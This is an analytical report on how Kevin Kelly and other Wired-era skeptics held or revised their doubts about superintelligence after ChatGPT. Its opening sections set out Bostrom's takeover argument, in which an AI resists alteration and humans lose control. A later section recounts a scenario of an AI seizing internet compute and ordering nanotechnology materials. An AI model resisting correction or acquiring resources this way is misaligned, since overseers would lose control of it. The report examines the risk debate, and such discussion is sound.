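# How Wired-era skeptics of superintelligence revised or held their views after ChatGPT

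## Who were the Wired-era skeptics, and what counts as a change of mind?

Kevin Kelly, Jaron Lanier, Rodney Brooks, Stewart Brand and Tim O'Reilly are writers and technologists who became known in the 1990s in the circle around Wired magazine. Much of what the first internet generation read about computers came from them or from people they published. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others began to warn that artificial intelligence might overpower humanity, and over the next few years most of the five replied that the fear was mistaken or misdirected. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have had four years of rapid progress in AI against which to check what they wrote.

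### Five people and their circle

Brand is the oldest, and many of the connections among the group are through him. He trained as a biologist and founded the Whole Earth Catalog, a guide to tools and books for people who wanted to teach themselves. The Computer History Museum also credits him with creating the Hackers Conference (1984), the early online community the WELL (1985), the consultancy Global Business Network (1987) and the Long Now Foundation (1996), which promotes long-term thinking and is building a clock to last 10,000 years.

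Brand hired Kelly in the early 1980s. According to the *Biography* on Kelly's website, Kelly edited the Whole Earth Review from 1984 to 1990, sat on the WELL's board, and was Wired's executive editor for its first seven years. He dropped out of university after a year and has no degree. In 2001 he and Brand started Long Bets to make people publicly accountable for their predictions. Peter Leyden, who worked with both men, writes in *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI* that Kelly considers Brand his mentor.

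Lanier founded VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual reality products. Microsoft's page on Lanier lists his current title as Prime Unifying Scientist, so he criticizes the AI industry from inside one of its largest firms. O'Reilly's company published the programming manuals that a generation of web developers learned from. Its *About* page describes both the Web 2.0 conferences that followed the dot-com crash and the 1998 meeting at which leaders of free software projects agreed on the term "open source". The company added a conference on AI in 2016.

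Brooks is the only one of the five who has run an AI laboratory. He directed MIT's AI laboratory and then its larger successor from 1997 to 2007, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and two later robotics companies.

They met, in print and in person, through Edge.org, the online salon of the publisher John Brockman. When Edge ran Lanier's talk *The Myth Of AI* (2014), it listed Brooks and Kelly among the respondents, along with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the danger seriously. Brooks and O'Reilly both answered Edge's question for 2015, "What do you think about machines that think?" At *Possible Minds*, a Long Now evening in February 2019, Brockman interviewed Brooks and Russell on stage, and Kelly ran the discussion afterwards. The five skeptics had been reading and answering one another for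 years, alongside informed opponents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

Brooks's laboratory work counts for a great deal on what a robot can do in an unfamiliar kitchen, but for less on when human-level AI will arrive, for a reason he gave himself. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), on the site Robohub, he cited a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no differently from non-experts, and both groups tended to predict a date 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Brooks concluded that nobody knows. That is a fair conclusion, but his own estimate of "most likely, centuries" in the same article doesn't fit well with it.

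Of the other four, Lanier came closest to technical work on AI. He had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition. O'Reilly gathered practitioners and listened to them. Kelly and Brand were editors who were good at asking experts questions, but this left them dependent on which experts they asked.

### The argument they were answering

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises faster and faster. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

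The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the case for worry its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In plain steps it runs like this:

1. Researchers build AGI.
2. AI research is itself intellectual work, so AGI can do it, in many copies and at high speed. Each improved system helps to make the next.
3. The resulting intelligence explosion, or simply a longer stretch of ordinary progress, ends in superintelligence.
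4. Such a system pursues whatever goals its makers' methods happened to give it. Nobody knows how to guarantee that those goals match what people want, and greater intelligence does not correct them.
5. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, acquires resources and prevents people from altering it. The system therefore has a reason to resist control, even if nobody gave it a wish for power.
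6. People cannot outwit it. They lose control for good, and may die out.

An intelligence explosion would make all this more sudden, but the argument doesn't depend on one. A superintelligence that took sixty years to arrive would still have goals, and people would still have to get them right. So a critic who shows that AI will not improve itself explosively has shown only that people have more time to get those goals right.

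None of the six steps involves malice, and much of the early debate missed this. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply to Brooks's 2014 article. It praised Brooks for clearing up myths about current AI, but complained that the public debate had become about people's associations with the word "AI" rather than Bostrom's claims. The complaint was reasonable, because Brooks had argued against "malevolent AI", a machine that intends to harm people, while Bostrom's argument requires only a machine whose goals differ from ours.

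Three years later, Brooks (2017) did address the version of the argument that doesn't involve malice, separately from the evil robots of film. He quoted the standard example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which starts converting all the matter it can reach into them. He answered that no such program could ever exist, because anything clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Defenders of the argument reply that a swindler understands his victim's wishes very well without being moved by them. Brooks gave a reason to expect that such a machine would understand what people want, but no reason to expect that it would want the same thing.

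Brooks also disagreed with Russell and others who wanted mathematical guarantees that an AI's goals would match human ones. He thought this a vain hope, and pointed out that people lived for thousands of years with horses, strong animals with desires of their own, and had "not a single theorem about horses." His point about proofs is sound, but it is reassuring only if AI stays less intelligent than people, as horses have, and those worried about superintelligence expect that it won't.

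People also used the word AGI to mean different things. In 2017 Brooks used it for "autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world", with a continuing existence of their own. By that standard, a program could outperform professionals at every desk job and still not be AGI. When Brooks calls AGI distant and the head of an AI company calls it close, they may still agree on what the next machine will do.

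### Impossible, far off, harmless

People who dismiss the argument tend to treat three claims as one: that superintelligence is impossible or the word is meaningless, that it is far off, and that it is not dangerous. Each can be true without the others. Someone may expect superintelligence in 2200 and think it will be lethal, or expect it in five years and look forward to it. A person who finds "smarter than humans" meaningless would still have to deal with a machine that beats people at persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

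The claims also differ in how easily events can test them. Claims about how far off superintelligence is are the easiest to check, because they can be compared with what machines can do by a given date. In 2017 Brooks said that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and language models now can. The claim that superintelligence is meaningless is about concepts, so no test score can refute it outright, though it becomes less useful as machines pass people on more measures. Claims of harmlessness are the hardest to settle, because a decade without incident from weak systems is little evidence about strong ones.

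Before November 2022 the five stood as follows.

- Kelly, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept and an AI takeover a myth, while granting that the claims he attacked "might be true in the future".
- Lanier denied that AI exists as a thing in its own right, and called the fear of a machine takeover a misdirection from what people do with technology.
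- Brooks denied that superintelligence was near and that it was dangerous, but never that it was possible; he wrote that he would not have entered the field otherwise.
- O'Reilly denied none of the three, and in *What If We Are the MicroBiome of the Silicon AI?* (2015) he questioned only the assumption that an AI would be an individual mind, separate from the people connected to it.
- Brand has no clear denial on record, and belongs in this company for his influence on it more than for any argument about superintelligence.

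"Skeptic" is therefore a loose word for the group. It fits Brooks and Kelly well, Lanier in his own way, O'Reilly only in part, and Brand hardly at all.

### What happened after 2022

Four public events set off most of their later statements.

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. Behind it was a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.
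- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause work on the most advanced systems for at least six months. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it.
- May 2023: technology executives, researchers and academics, more than 350 of them, signed a one-sentence statement on extinction.
- 2025 and 2026: capable agents arrived. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps using software tools, with little human direction.

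The pause letter and the extinction statement asked for different things, so a reaction to one is poor evidence of a view on the other. The letter proposed a six-month pause, which someone worried about the danger could consider useless. Someone who thought the danger remote could still welcome a pause for the sake of jobs and honest information. Some critics objected to the letter's whole framing. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres said that the movement behind the letter had helped create the problem by promoting AGI as humanity's savior, which attracted billionaires and then companies.

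The signers of the May statement put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as nuclear war and pandemics and called reducing it "a global priority", but proposed no policy. *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a New York Times essay, quoted the statement a month later. Other researchers replied to the statement within about a day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They granted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity. They still would not call preventing this a global priority, because they thought people misusing AI could do the same kinds of harm, and that this was far more likely and would happen much sooner.

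The researchers who held that last position ranked another danger above superintelligence. They did not say that superintelligence was impossible, distant or safe, and anyone who accepts all six steps of Bostrom's argument could consistently rank the dangers the same way. This position is easy to mistake for denial, and the distinction matters in reading Lanier and O'Reilly because both have spent much of their effort on dangers that come from people and companies.

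### What counts as a change of mind

A hypothetical columnist wrote in 2016 that no computer would ever diagnose illness as well as a doctor, because diagnosis depends on examining a body. She returns to the subject in 2026. She has dropped the argument if she writes that software now diagnoses as well as most doctors and that she overrated the examination, or if she defends doctors at length on other grounds without mentioning the examination. She has narrowed it if she now says the argument applies only to complaints that a doctor finds by touch. She has held it if she makes the same claim for the same reason. She has hardened it if she says no computer will ever be of any use in diagnosis, even as an assistant.

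This report gives a verdict on each argument rather than on its author, since the same author may drop one argument and harden another within a year. The verdict doesn't rate the quality of the author's thinking. An author who holds firm may be stubborn or correct, and one who changes his view may be following his original argument. Kelly, for example, wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence "to date" for the assumptions behind a takeover, which would require him to change his view if evidence turned up.

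Warning about a different danger does not count as a change of mind about superintelligence. On 27 November 2022, three days before ChatGPT appeared, the Guardian published an interview in which Lanier said, "I still think extinction is on the table as an outcome", as reprinted in AlterNet's *Jaron Lanier* (2022). He was talking about hidden influence on digital platforms and whether people could still coordinate well enough to deal with problems such as the climate, not about superintelligent machines. Anyone who read that sentence six months later, beside the extinction statement, could have mistaken him for a convert.

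Tone is similarly misleading, because an author can grow warmer toward AI, or more anxious about it, without changing any premises. In 2025, Leyden found that Kelly had many plans for what AI could do by 2050 but still did not believe in the Singularity, the idea that AI will soon pass human intelligence and then improve itself beyond anyone's control.

Silence is the easiest of the three to read too much into. People stop writing about a subject because they are busy or old, because no editor asks, or because they choose to avoid it. When the journalist David Ewing Duncan asked Kelly about his fears for *When the Future Was Fab*, Kelly said he did not like to discuss them, "not because I don't believe things could go wrong", but because so many other people already did. He preferred to spend his time on stories of AI going right. A reader who counted the warnings in his published work would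 underestimate how much he worries, and could not tell from the count whether his level of worry had changed.

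## Does Kevin Kelly still call superhuman AI a myth?

Kelly has explained in detail why he doubts superhuman AI, and he has returned to his reasons often. Most of them go back to *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, also titled *The AI Cargo Cult*, which appears on The Technium and which Wired published on 25 April 2017. Audiences at his talks kept asking him whether AI would become so much smarter than people that it would take their jobs and resources and drive them extinct. Kelly answered that this scenario rests on five assumptions with no evidence behind them, and he proposed five "heresies" in their place.

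| What Kelly took believers to assume | What he thought likelier |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept |
| Engineers will make AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| Silicon can host human intelligence | Cost will constrain any copy of human thinking in another material |
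| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The rows do not line up perfectly, because Kelly dealt with exponential growth in his discussion of limits. The first four rows concern whether a superhuman AI could exist. The last row is his case against thinkism, the belief that a shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding progress back, and it concerns what such an AI could do.

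He ended by admitting that he could be wrong. He wrote that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence, or find that intelligence is infinite in every direction. He therefore considered the chance of an AI singularity "greater than zero", though he thought the evidence made it very unlikely.

Nine years later, the religious side of the story still amuses Kelly. In September 2026 he told the historian Nils Gilman that there was something to the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". Gilman wrote up their conversation in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026). To that extent Kelly still thinks superhuman AI is a myth, although his reasons have changed more than his tone.

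### Squirrels, calculators and the ladder

Kelly complained that Bostrom and others draw intelligence as a line on a graph, with a small animal near the bottom, a genius higher up and plenty of room above the genius. He compared this to the old ladder of evolution, in which fish led to reptiles and reptiles to mammals. A better chart of life is a disk, with the oldest forms at the center and every living species on the rim, because cockroaches have been evolving for exactly as long as people have. Kelly thought a chart of minds should look similar. If intelligence were one quantity, someone should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by it, but nobody can. A squirrel is dim in most ways, yet it remembers for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

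He reasoned about machines in the same way. Calculators already beat everyone at arithmetic and search engines beat everyone at recall, yet people did not call Google superhuman, because humans could still do many other things better. Kelly expected that future AIs would outperform people at more tasks and that some would think in ways no animal does. He called them alien intelligences and considered this difference their main asset, since a hard scientific problem might need a kind of thought that people lack.

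Two claims in the essay conflict. Kelly wrote that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but also that "no one entity will do all we do better". The second claim is a useful prediction because a single machine that did everything better would refute it. But then "smarter than humans" has at least one clear meaning, which is being better than humans at everything they do.

Kelly repeated this view almost unchanged in *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), a memo he wrote for Wired's Middle East edition in November 2024 and posted on The Technium nine months later. He still held that intelligence is not a ladder and that AIs could go beyond people in the way whale intelligence already does. He added that he thought the memo still held up.

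The change came in March 2026 with *Three Modes of Cognition*, published on The Technium. Kelly wrote that science has no periodic table of thinking yet, so in the meantime he proposed three broad ingredients of a human-like intelligence.

- **Knowledge reasoning** is what LLMs have. It comes from taking in nearly everything that people have written, and Kelly credits it with answering questions, doing research, working out intellectual problems, carrying out digital tasks and perhaps having new ideas.
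- **World sense** is a grasp of how physical things behave, which a machine gets from video or from driving rather than from text. A child of five knows that an object does not vanish when it goes out of sight. Kelly thinks that Waymo's cars have enough of this sense to drive better than people, but that most AIs lack it.
- **Continuous learning** is the ability to get better on the job, by remembering mistakes and corrections. Kelly found it absent from AI, and thought this a major reason why agents had not replaced human workers.

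Of knowledge reasoning he wrote that it already "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans".

In 2017 Kelly had already allowed that machines could beat people one dimension at a time, so his new view isn't a plain reversal. He could say he is treating language models as he treated calculators then, and the new essay supports him, since it opens by calling intelligence a compound of simpler elements. But the dimension is now wider. Machines that beat people at arithmetic and recall still leave them nearly all intellectual work. Research, problem-solving and digital tasks are a large part of paid intellectual work, and Kelly wrote that one LLM can supply a whole country of PhD experts. He came close to announcing AGI, with learning on the job as the big exception.

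Kelly also asked what LLMs lack "before they can actually replace humans", though he had called such comparisons of whole minds meaningless.

### The two missing pieces

An obstacle in the nature of intelligence would be permanent, but engineers can work on a missing ingredient, and Kelly has watched them do so. In March he named Genie 3, a Google system that learned from huge numbers of online videos, as one of the layers robots would need on top of language models. On 30 October 2026 he linked to its successor, Genie 4, which generates 3D scenes that users can move through, and wrote that "we now have a genuine world model". The entry is in the weekly links on the same page as The Technium's *Slop Style*.

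Kelly doesn't expect robots to catch up with people right away. In a post of 14 September 2026, relayed by RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, an automated copy of his blog's feed, he described a bet he had made earlier that year with the writer Craig Mod. Mod felt sure that robots would soon play basketball better than people. Kelly bet against it, though he called the prediction reasonable, given how fast robots had progressed at sprinting and kicking balls. The bet is consistent with his view that world sense is still scarce, and it also requires "better than humans" to have a clear meaning, at least in basketball.

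His account of continuous learning was partly out of date when he wrote it. He said that ChatGPT forgets every correction by the next conversation, and that models get smarter only once a year or so, when their makers retrain them. But ChatGPT has been able to keep notes between conversations since 2024, and by 2026 the leading companies were releasing new models every few months. His underlying point still holds, because notes don't change the network itself, and keeping a record of past mistakes is not the same as acquiring a skill.

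In his links for 13 November 2026, Kelly told readers, "You should be changing your mind about AI at least every 12 months." The line appeared beside the title of *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), for which the Stanford researchers Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about LLMs on 20 more recent models. The 12-month figure appears to be Kelly's own. Queen and Zou found that most of the findings had either stopped being true or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. The blogger Stephen Turner, in a post on the study also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), wrote of "a few months".

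By September 2026, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, which Queen and Zou defined as having a fifth or less of the original effect left. Another 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references, while those that lasted had more to do with models' preferences and judgments. Kelly's list of what AI lacks also consists of failures of ability, which, by the evidence he recommended, are the kind of claim that expires first.

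### One machine that wins where it counts

Even if Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, a machine could still be better than people on all those that matter. The scores below, out of 100, are invented.

| Ability | Expert person | Squirrel | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Persuading people | 60 | 0 | 75 | 85 |
| Planning research | 60 | 0 | 80 | 85 |
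| Learning on the job | 60 | 20 | 10 | 75 |
| Finding buried acorns | 5 | 95 | 1 | 2 |

Machine A is roughly the LLM of Kelly's March essay. Whether it is smarter than the person depends entirely on how much weight each ability gets. With equal weights, its scores on the first four rows add up to 255 and the person's to 240, but if learning on the job counts double, the person leads by 300 to 265. Since no fact of nature determines the weights, Kelly's complaint about the phrase "smarter than humans" is fair for machines like A.

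Machine B, by contrast, beats the person on each of the first four rows, so it comes out ahead on them however they are weighted. It loses at finding acorns, but it is smarter than the person in every way that bears on running a company or a laboratory. We can see this without a single scale of intelligence or a ranking of parrots and octopuses. Similarly, squirrels beat people on one row, but people still decide whether to cut down the forest.

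Kelly's best reply is to question the choice of rows. People list the abilities they know and prize, and he argued in 2017 that most kinds of cognition remain undiscovered. A reviewer on The New Atlantis's site, who has little liking for Kelly's futurism, praised the essay on this point, saying that believers in general intelligence commit "false reification" by treating a loose concept as a bounded thing. More recently, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas have argued that intelligence is plural and social, according to the summary in MindBlog's *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). On their view, a column of scores for one isolated mind leaves out a good deal, including the colleagues, libraries and instruments on which the person's 60 for planning research depends.

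That argument works well against the claim that B is three times as smart as a person, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears B. Programming, persuasion and research belong on the list whatever else scientists discover, because one party uses them to prevail over another. An unknown ability at which people excel would protect them only if it helped them keep control.

By August 2026 Kelly no longer claimed to know, as he had in 2017, whether intelligence has one dimension or many. In The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence*, he compared AI to the steam engine, which engineers spent decades improving by trial and error because they had no theory of heat. He listed what nobody knows about intelligence, including what the smallest thing that produces it is, how to measure it, and whether machines and people share some ingredient. On whether it has one dimension or many, he wrote,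 "We don't know that either."

So Kelly has narrowed his claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. He now compares machines with people within very broad modes of thinking, and finds machines far ahead in one of them. All that remains of his original claim is that no single score covers every kind of thinking, and in August he treated even that as an open question.

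### The Swiss Army knife

Kelly's other defense is to deny that anyone can build machine B, because he claims that no mind is general. He argued in 2017 that human intelligence is a very specific kind, which evolved so that one species could survive on one planet, and that it occupies a corner of the space of possible minds. He has kept this view, telling a podcast by the media company Every that "We're an edge species". He added an engineering maxim that nobody can optimize everything at once. Like a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably but none very well, a do-everything mind would lose to specialists at each task.

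If the remark about the corner is true, and human intelligence occupies a small, specific part of the space of possible minds, then AGI is easier to build. A machine would have to cover only that part, not the whole space, to do people's work.

The maxim holds when resources are fixed. A chef's knife cuts better than a pocketknife of the same price, but an expensive pocketknife may cut better than a cheap chef's knife. The human brain runs on about 25 watts, a figure Kelly often quotes, while he says the computing centers behind today's best AIs use gigawatts. One gigawatt would run 40 million brains. Chips use power far less efficiently than brains do, so the comparison overstates what they can do, but a system with so much more power can still be good at many things. A specialist machine of the same size might beat it at every task, but the system would still be superintelligent if it beat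 every person at all of them.

Kelly has also softened his position on generality. In October 2026 he described the current frontier models as generalists, trained on everything and aimed at everyone for all problems, though he meant it as a complaint about their blandness. Then, in a post on The Technium about AI-made entertainment, he marveled at agents that turn scientific papers into music videos. By his count, this takes command of the science and skill in composing, writing lyrics, choreography and cinematography. Very few people could even attempt it, and he called it "a job for a superhuman". He was writing playfully about pop songs, so the word may not mean much. Still, an agent that does five things well enough to amaze him goes beyond the knife in his 2017 analogy, which did a bunch of things okay.

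Kelly still thinks AIs will specialize. In November he wrote that one AI will quickly finish a task that another gets stuck on, and that people will hire other people's AIs when those are cheaper, faster or better. His idea of a swarm of AIs comes from this reasoning.

"Swarm Intelligence", which Kelly posted on 12 October 2026, describes a world 50 years from now that he thinks is likelier than the usual expectation of "one huge AI in the sky". In this world, AI is everywhere and goes unnoticed until it fails. It consists of vast numbers of AIs, some about as smart as an insect and others brilliant at mathematics, that depend on one another as the species of a coral reef do. They need shared protocols to negotiate and build reputations. Parasites and scams spread among them, so people develop an immune system of agents that hunt bad agents. The system seizes up if the AIs have too many connections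 and falls apart if they have too few, so sudden collapse is a major danger. No company or government controls the whole system. People manage it as gardeners do, with fences and constant tending, because no one can understand every part.

Kelly's swarm is a plausible forecast of the industry, since there are already many models from many makers and agents have begun to hire other agents. But it gives very little reason to doubt superhuman AI. Kelly expects the swarm to be more powerful than its parts, which include the best frontier models of the day. If today's models already exceed people at knowledge reasoning, the swarm of the 2070s will be superhuman by any standard, even if none of its members is. Bostrom's 2014 book called that case collective superintelligence and treated it as one of the forms superintelligence might take. Kelly also writes that it will be hard to tell where one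 mind in the swarm ends and another begins, in which case it hardly matters whether "no one entity" does everything better than we do.

Kelly has also narrowed his claim that no mind can be general. He used to say that an all-purpose AI would be mediocre at everything. He now says that it will not be the best or cheapest choice for every job, which people who expect superhuman AI can accept without changing their view.

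### Wet brains and dry silicon

Those who expect machines to think like people often appeal to the Church–Turing hypothesis, which holds that any universal computer can carry out any computation that another can. Kelly objected in 2017 that the hypothesis assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has, and that a thought that arrives too late may be worthless. He argued that machines made of different materials are not equivalent once time counts, and that the only way to get very human-like thinking is to run it on very human-like wet tissue. He added that such tissue would be very expensive to grow, and that the more it resembled a brain, the more sensible it would be to have a child instead, which takes nine months.

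If all of this is true, AI will not think quite as people do, but we can't infer from this how well it will think. A machine that proves a theorem by a route no mathematician would take has still proved the theorem. Kelly himself called the difference a feature. The argument about tissue therefore supports his prediction of alien minds, but not his claim that superhuman ones are a myth. His appeal to real time can also be used against him, since a transistor switches millions of times faster than a nerve cell fires.

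Kelly still predicts that AI minds will be alien. In the 2024 memo on The Technium he wrote that not one species of AI will think like a human, and he expects the swarm to be "certainly unhuman". But he no longer argues that intelligence depends on the tissue it runs on. In March 2026 he wrote that his three modes "together can make something like a human intelligence", without mentioning what they run on, and he blamed the absence of continuous learning on a lack of "software genius". In August he said that nobody knows whether people and machines share a universal ingredient. He also bet that building a thousand AIs under a real theory of intelligence would teach us more about our brains than a century of neuroscience has. That bet would be odd if he still thought silicon couldn't reproduce what brains do, because studying AIs would then reveal little about brains.

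Kelly has never explicitly disowned the substrate argument. But he has explained at length what separates current AI from human intelligence and no longer mentions tissue, which amounts to dropping the argument.

### Limits, and the curve that only the inputs follow

Kelly's remaining claim has two parts. In 2017 he wrote that temperature, speed, space and time are all finite, so reason should be finite too, although cosmologists do not know whether space is. He then asked what evidence there was that human intelligence is not the limit.

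A limit can exist and be very far away. The speed of light is finite, but an airliner that flies about 20 times as fast as the best sprinter runs is still more than a million times slower than light. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit for all possible minds were exactly at the level of the human brain, which runs on 25 watts and has to fit through a birth canal. Kelly has since supplied the evidence he asked for, because if LLMs greatly exceed people at knowledge reasoning, then people were not the limit there. In August 2026 he asked whether today's LLMs have come 1 percent or 90 percent of the way to what a chip can physically do, and hoped we could learn the answer from a theory.

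The other part concerns growth. Kelly could find no sign that AI was growing exponentially, by which he meant doubling in power at regular intervals. Only the inputs, money and computing power, were growing like that. Experts told him that no measure of the output existed, which was true enough in 2017, though researchers have built several since. He also wrote to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for predicting the Singularity. Kurzweil replied that each new level of AI takes exponentially more effort than the one before, but the levels arrive at a steady pace because the effort also grows exponentially.

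If a system's level rises by one each time the effort behind it doubles, then level = log₂(effort). If effort also doubles every two years, the system gains one level every two years, which is a straight line. Kelly concluded that there was no explosion, only something like the opposite, and on these assumptions he was right. But a steadily rising line eventually passes any fixed level, including the human one. Kurzweil said as much in the same message that Kelly used as evidence against an explosion. He wrote that AI was not many levels away from what the human neocortex can do, and that his forecast of human-level AI in 2029, then 12 years away, still looked "comfortable".

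Kelly made the same argument in the 2024 memo. He wrote that a modest improvement in reasoning takes exponentially more data and computing, and so "We have time." In October 2026 he added that the computing an AI needs for a given capability has halved about every eight months, and that with better chips the cost halves every six or seven. At that rate the same money buys three to four times as much each year, and if Kurzweil's picture is right, new levels would keep arriving even if nobody spent more. Kelly used the figures to argue that people will soon own an AI as good as today's best. They also mean that the need for more data and computing slows progress less than he had assumed.

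Kelly made a different argument to Gilman. He said that a singularity is visible only in retrospect, as language was, and that if progress is exponential, every point on the curve looks like the moment before liftoff, so the Singularity will always be about to happen. An exponential curve does have the same shape everywhere, but it can still cross an important threshold. An epidemic, for example, can fill a hospital's fixed number of beds. For AI, the corresponding threshold is being able to do AI research without people, and whether AI has reached it depends on the work it can do rather than the shape of the curve.

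Kelly still maintains that intelligence is finite and that only its inputs grow exponentially, but he has not kept his suggestion that people might already be at the limit. His remark about Hans Moravec is therefore surprising. According to RSS Parrot, on 31 July 2026 he recommended a profile of the roboticist and "his correct prediction 40 years of AGI in 2028", adding that Moravec was both right and wrong.

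The forecast comes from Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of his return to public view, describes his method. Moravec worked out how many operations per second the human retina performs and scaled the number up to the whole brain, which gave 10 trillion. He then estimated how much computation a dollar had bought over the past century, from clerks with pencils to mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and silicon chips. On a logarithmic chart, he drew a flat line for people and a rising line for machines that crossed about 40 years in the future.

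That chart contains almost everything Kelly objected to in 2017: intelligence is a single quantity, human intelligence is a point on that scale, and the rising line tracks an input, computing power. Yet Kelly called the prediction correct a year and a half before it was due. His note is a single line in a list of links, and he may have meant only that the date now looks likely to be right. If he expects AGI in 2028, he has accepted a date that Moravec based on the growth of computing power.

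Moravec told his interviewer that AI was broadly on the track he had foreseen, but that he had misjudged how it would work. He had expected a set of modules with hand-programmed abilities, but neural networks learned theirs from data. Kelly had the better instinct on this point. His 1994 book *Out of Control* was about systems that organize themselves from the bottom up. When he reread it this year, he called neural nets the prime example, according to Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994*. He also granted that deep learning had "worked much better than anyone predicted".

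## Why does Kelly think AI is unlikely to kill us?

Kelly now grants that LLMs reason from written knowledge far better than people do, so he needs another reason to think people are safe from the successors to LLMs. He has held since 2008 that intelligence gets little done by itself, and he calls the opposite belief thinkism. His attack on thinkism was the last of his five counter-claims in 2017, and the only one that still applies if someone builds a superhuman AI.

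In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), Kelly imagined that people would recognize a true smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to an essay from the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It emails orders to several laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers the ingredients for self-assembling nanotechnology.

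Kelly wrote that nothing in the universe seemed to rule out a machine as smart as people, "and probably (but not as surely) smarter", and that it might well arrive before 2045. He was more skeptical nine years later, when he called "smarter than humans" meaningless, so his recent concessions partly return him to his original position. He has not changed his mind about thinkism, and when he updated the old post in November 2025, he kept its assurance to readers that "you can relax."

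### Cells, colliders and calendar time

Kelly says that people who expect instant progress confuse intelligence with work. A scientist can't learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about every published paper, because some of the necessary data don't exist yet. Scientists need experiments to get the data, and the results often conflict, so they have to run more. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, no AI could study the record of nuclear fission and produce a working fusion reactor in a day, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

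In his 2017 essay on The Technium, Kelly argued that simulation can't fully get around this, because a model runs faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out. Adding detail slows it down, and a complete simulation of a human body would run slower than the body. Someone also has to test the model against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. Kelly allowed that rough models can pick out the most promising experiments. This is a larger concession than it may seem, because the details a model leaves out sometimes make almost no difference. Astronomers, for example, can predict an eclipse centuries ahead in a fraction of a second.

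Suppose a new drug takes one year of thinking and four years of experiments. An AI that thinks infinitely fast cuts the total from five years to four, so science speeds up by only a quarter. But if the AI also chooses its experiments so well that it needs only a tenth as many, the four years shrink in proportion and the total falls to about five months. Kelly is right if AI only makes thinking faster, but whether he is right in general depends on how much a better thinker can reduce the number of experiments needed.

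*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly's original post, addresses that question by listing four ways to speed up experimental work: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. The reply also gives examples of discoveries that people could have made earlier with existing materials if they had thought of them. The Greeks and Romans could have made hot air balloons, for instance, but nobody flew one until 1783.

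Its other main example is the Second World War, which it credits with producing radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years. That overstates the war's role, since radar was already in use before it. The example also supports Kelly as much as his critic, because the Manhattan Project's physicists worked out much of the theory of the bomb early on but then needed enormous factories to make the uranium and plutonium.

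A reader defended Kelly in a comment on his Substack early in 2026, arguing that even a perfect reasoner, which drew every valid inference from the available information, could not know things for which there is no evidence. The reader was attacking a recent paper in which Bostrom expects superintelligence to speed up medicine enormously. The reader is right about evidence, but nobody knows how many valid inferences people have missed in the evidence they already have.

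Kelly made the same argument about AI research in 2017, when he wrote that thinking hard about intelligence would not be enough to create more of it, and that researchers would also need data, experiments and trial and error. This is a fair objection to the idea that a machine could redesign itself overnight just by thinking. But AI experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for cells to grow. Many take minutes, though the largest training runs take months and cost a great deal. So the argument is much weaker for AI research, the one field where faster progress would produce an intelligence explosion.

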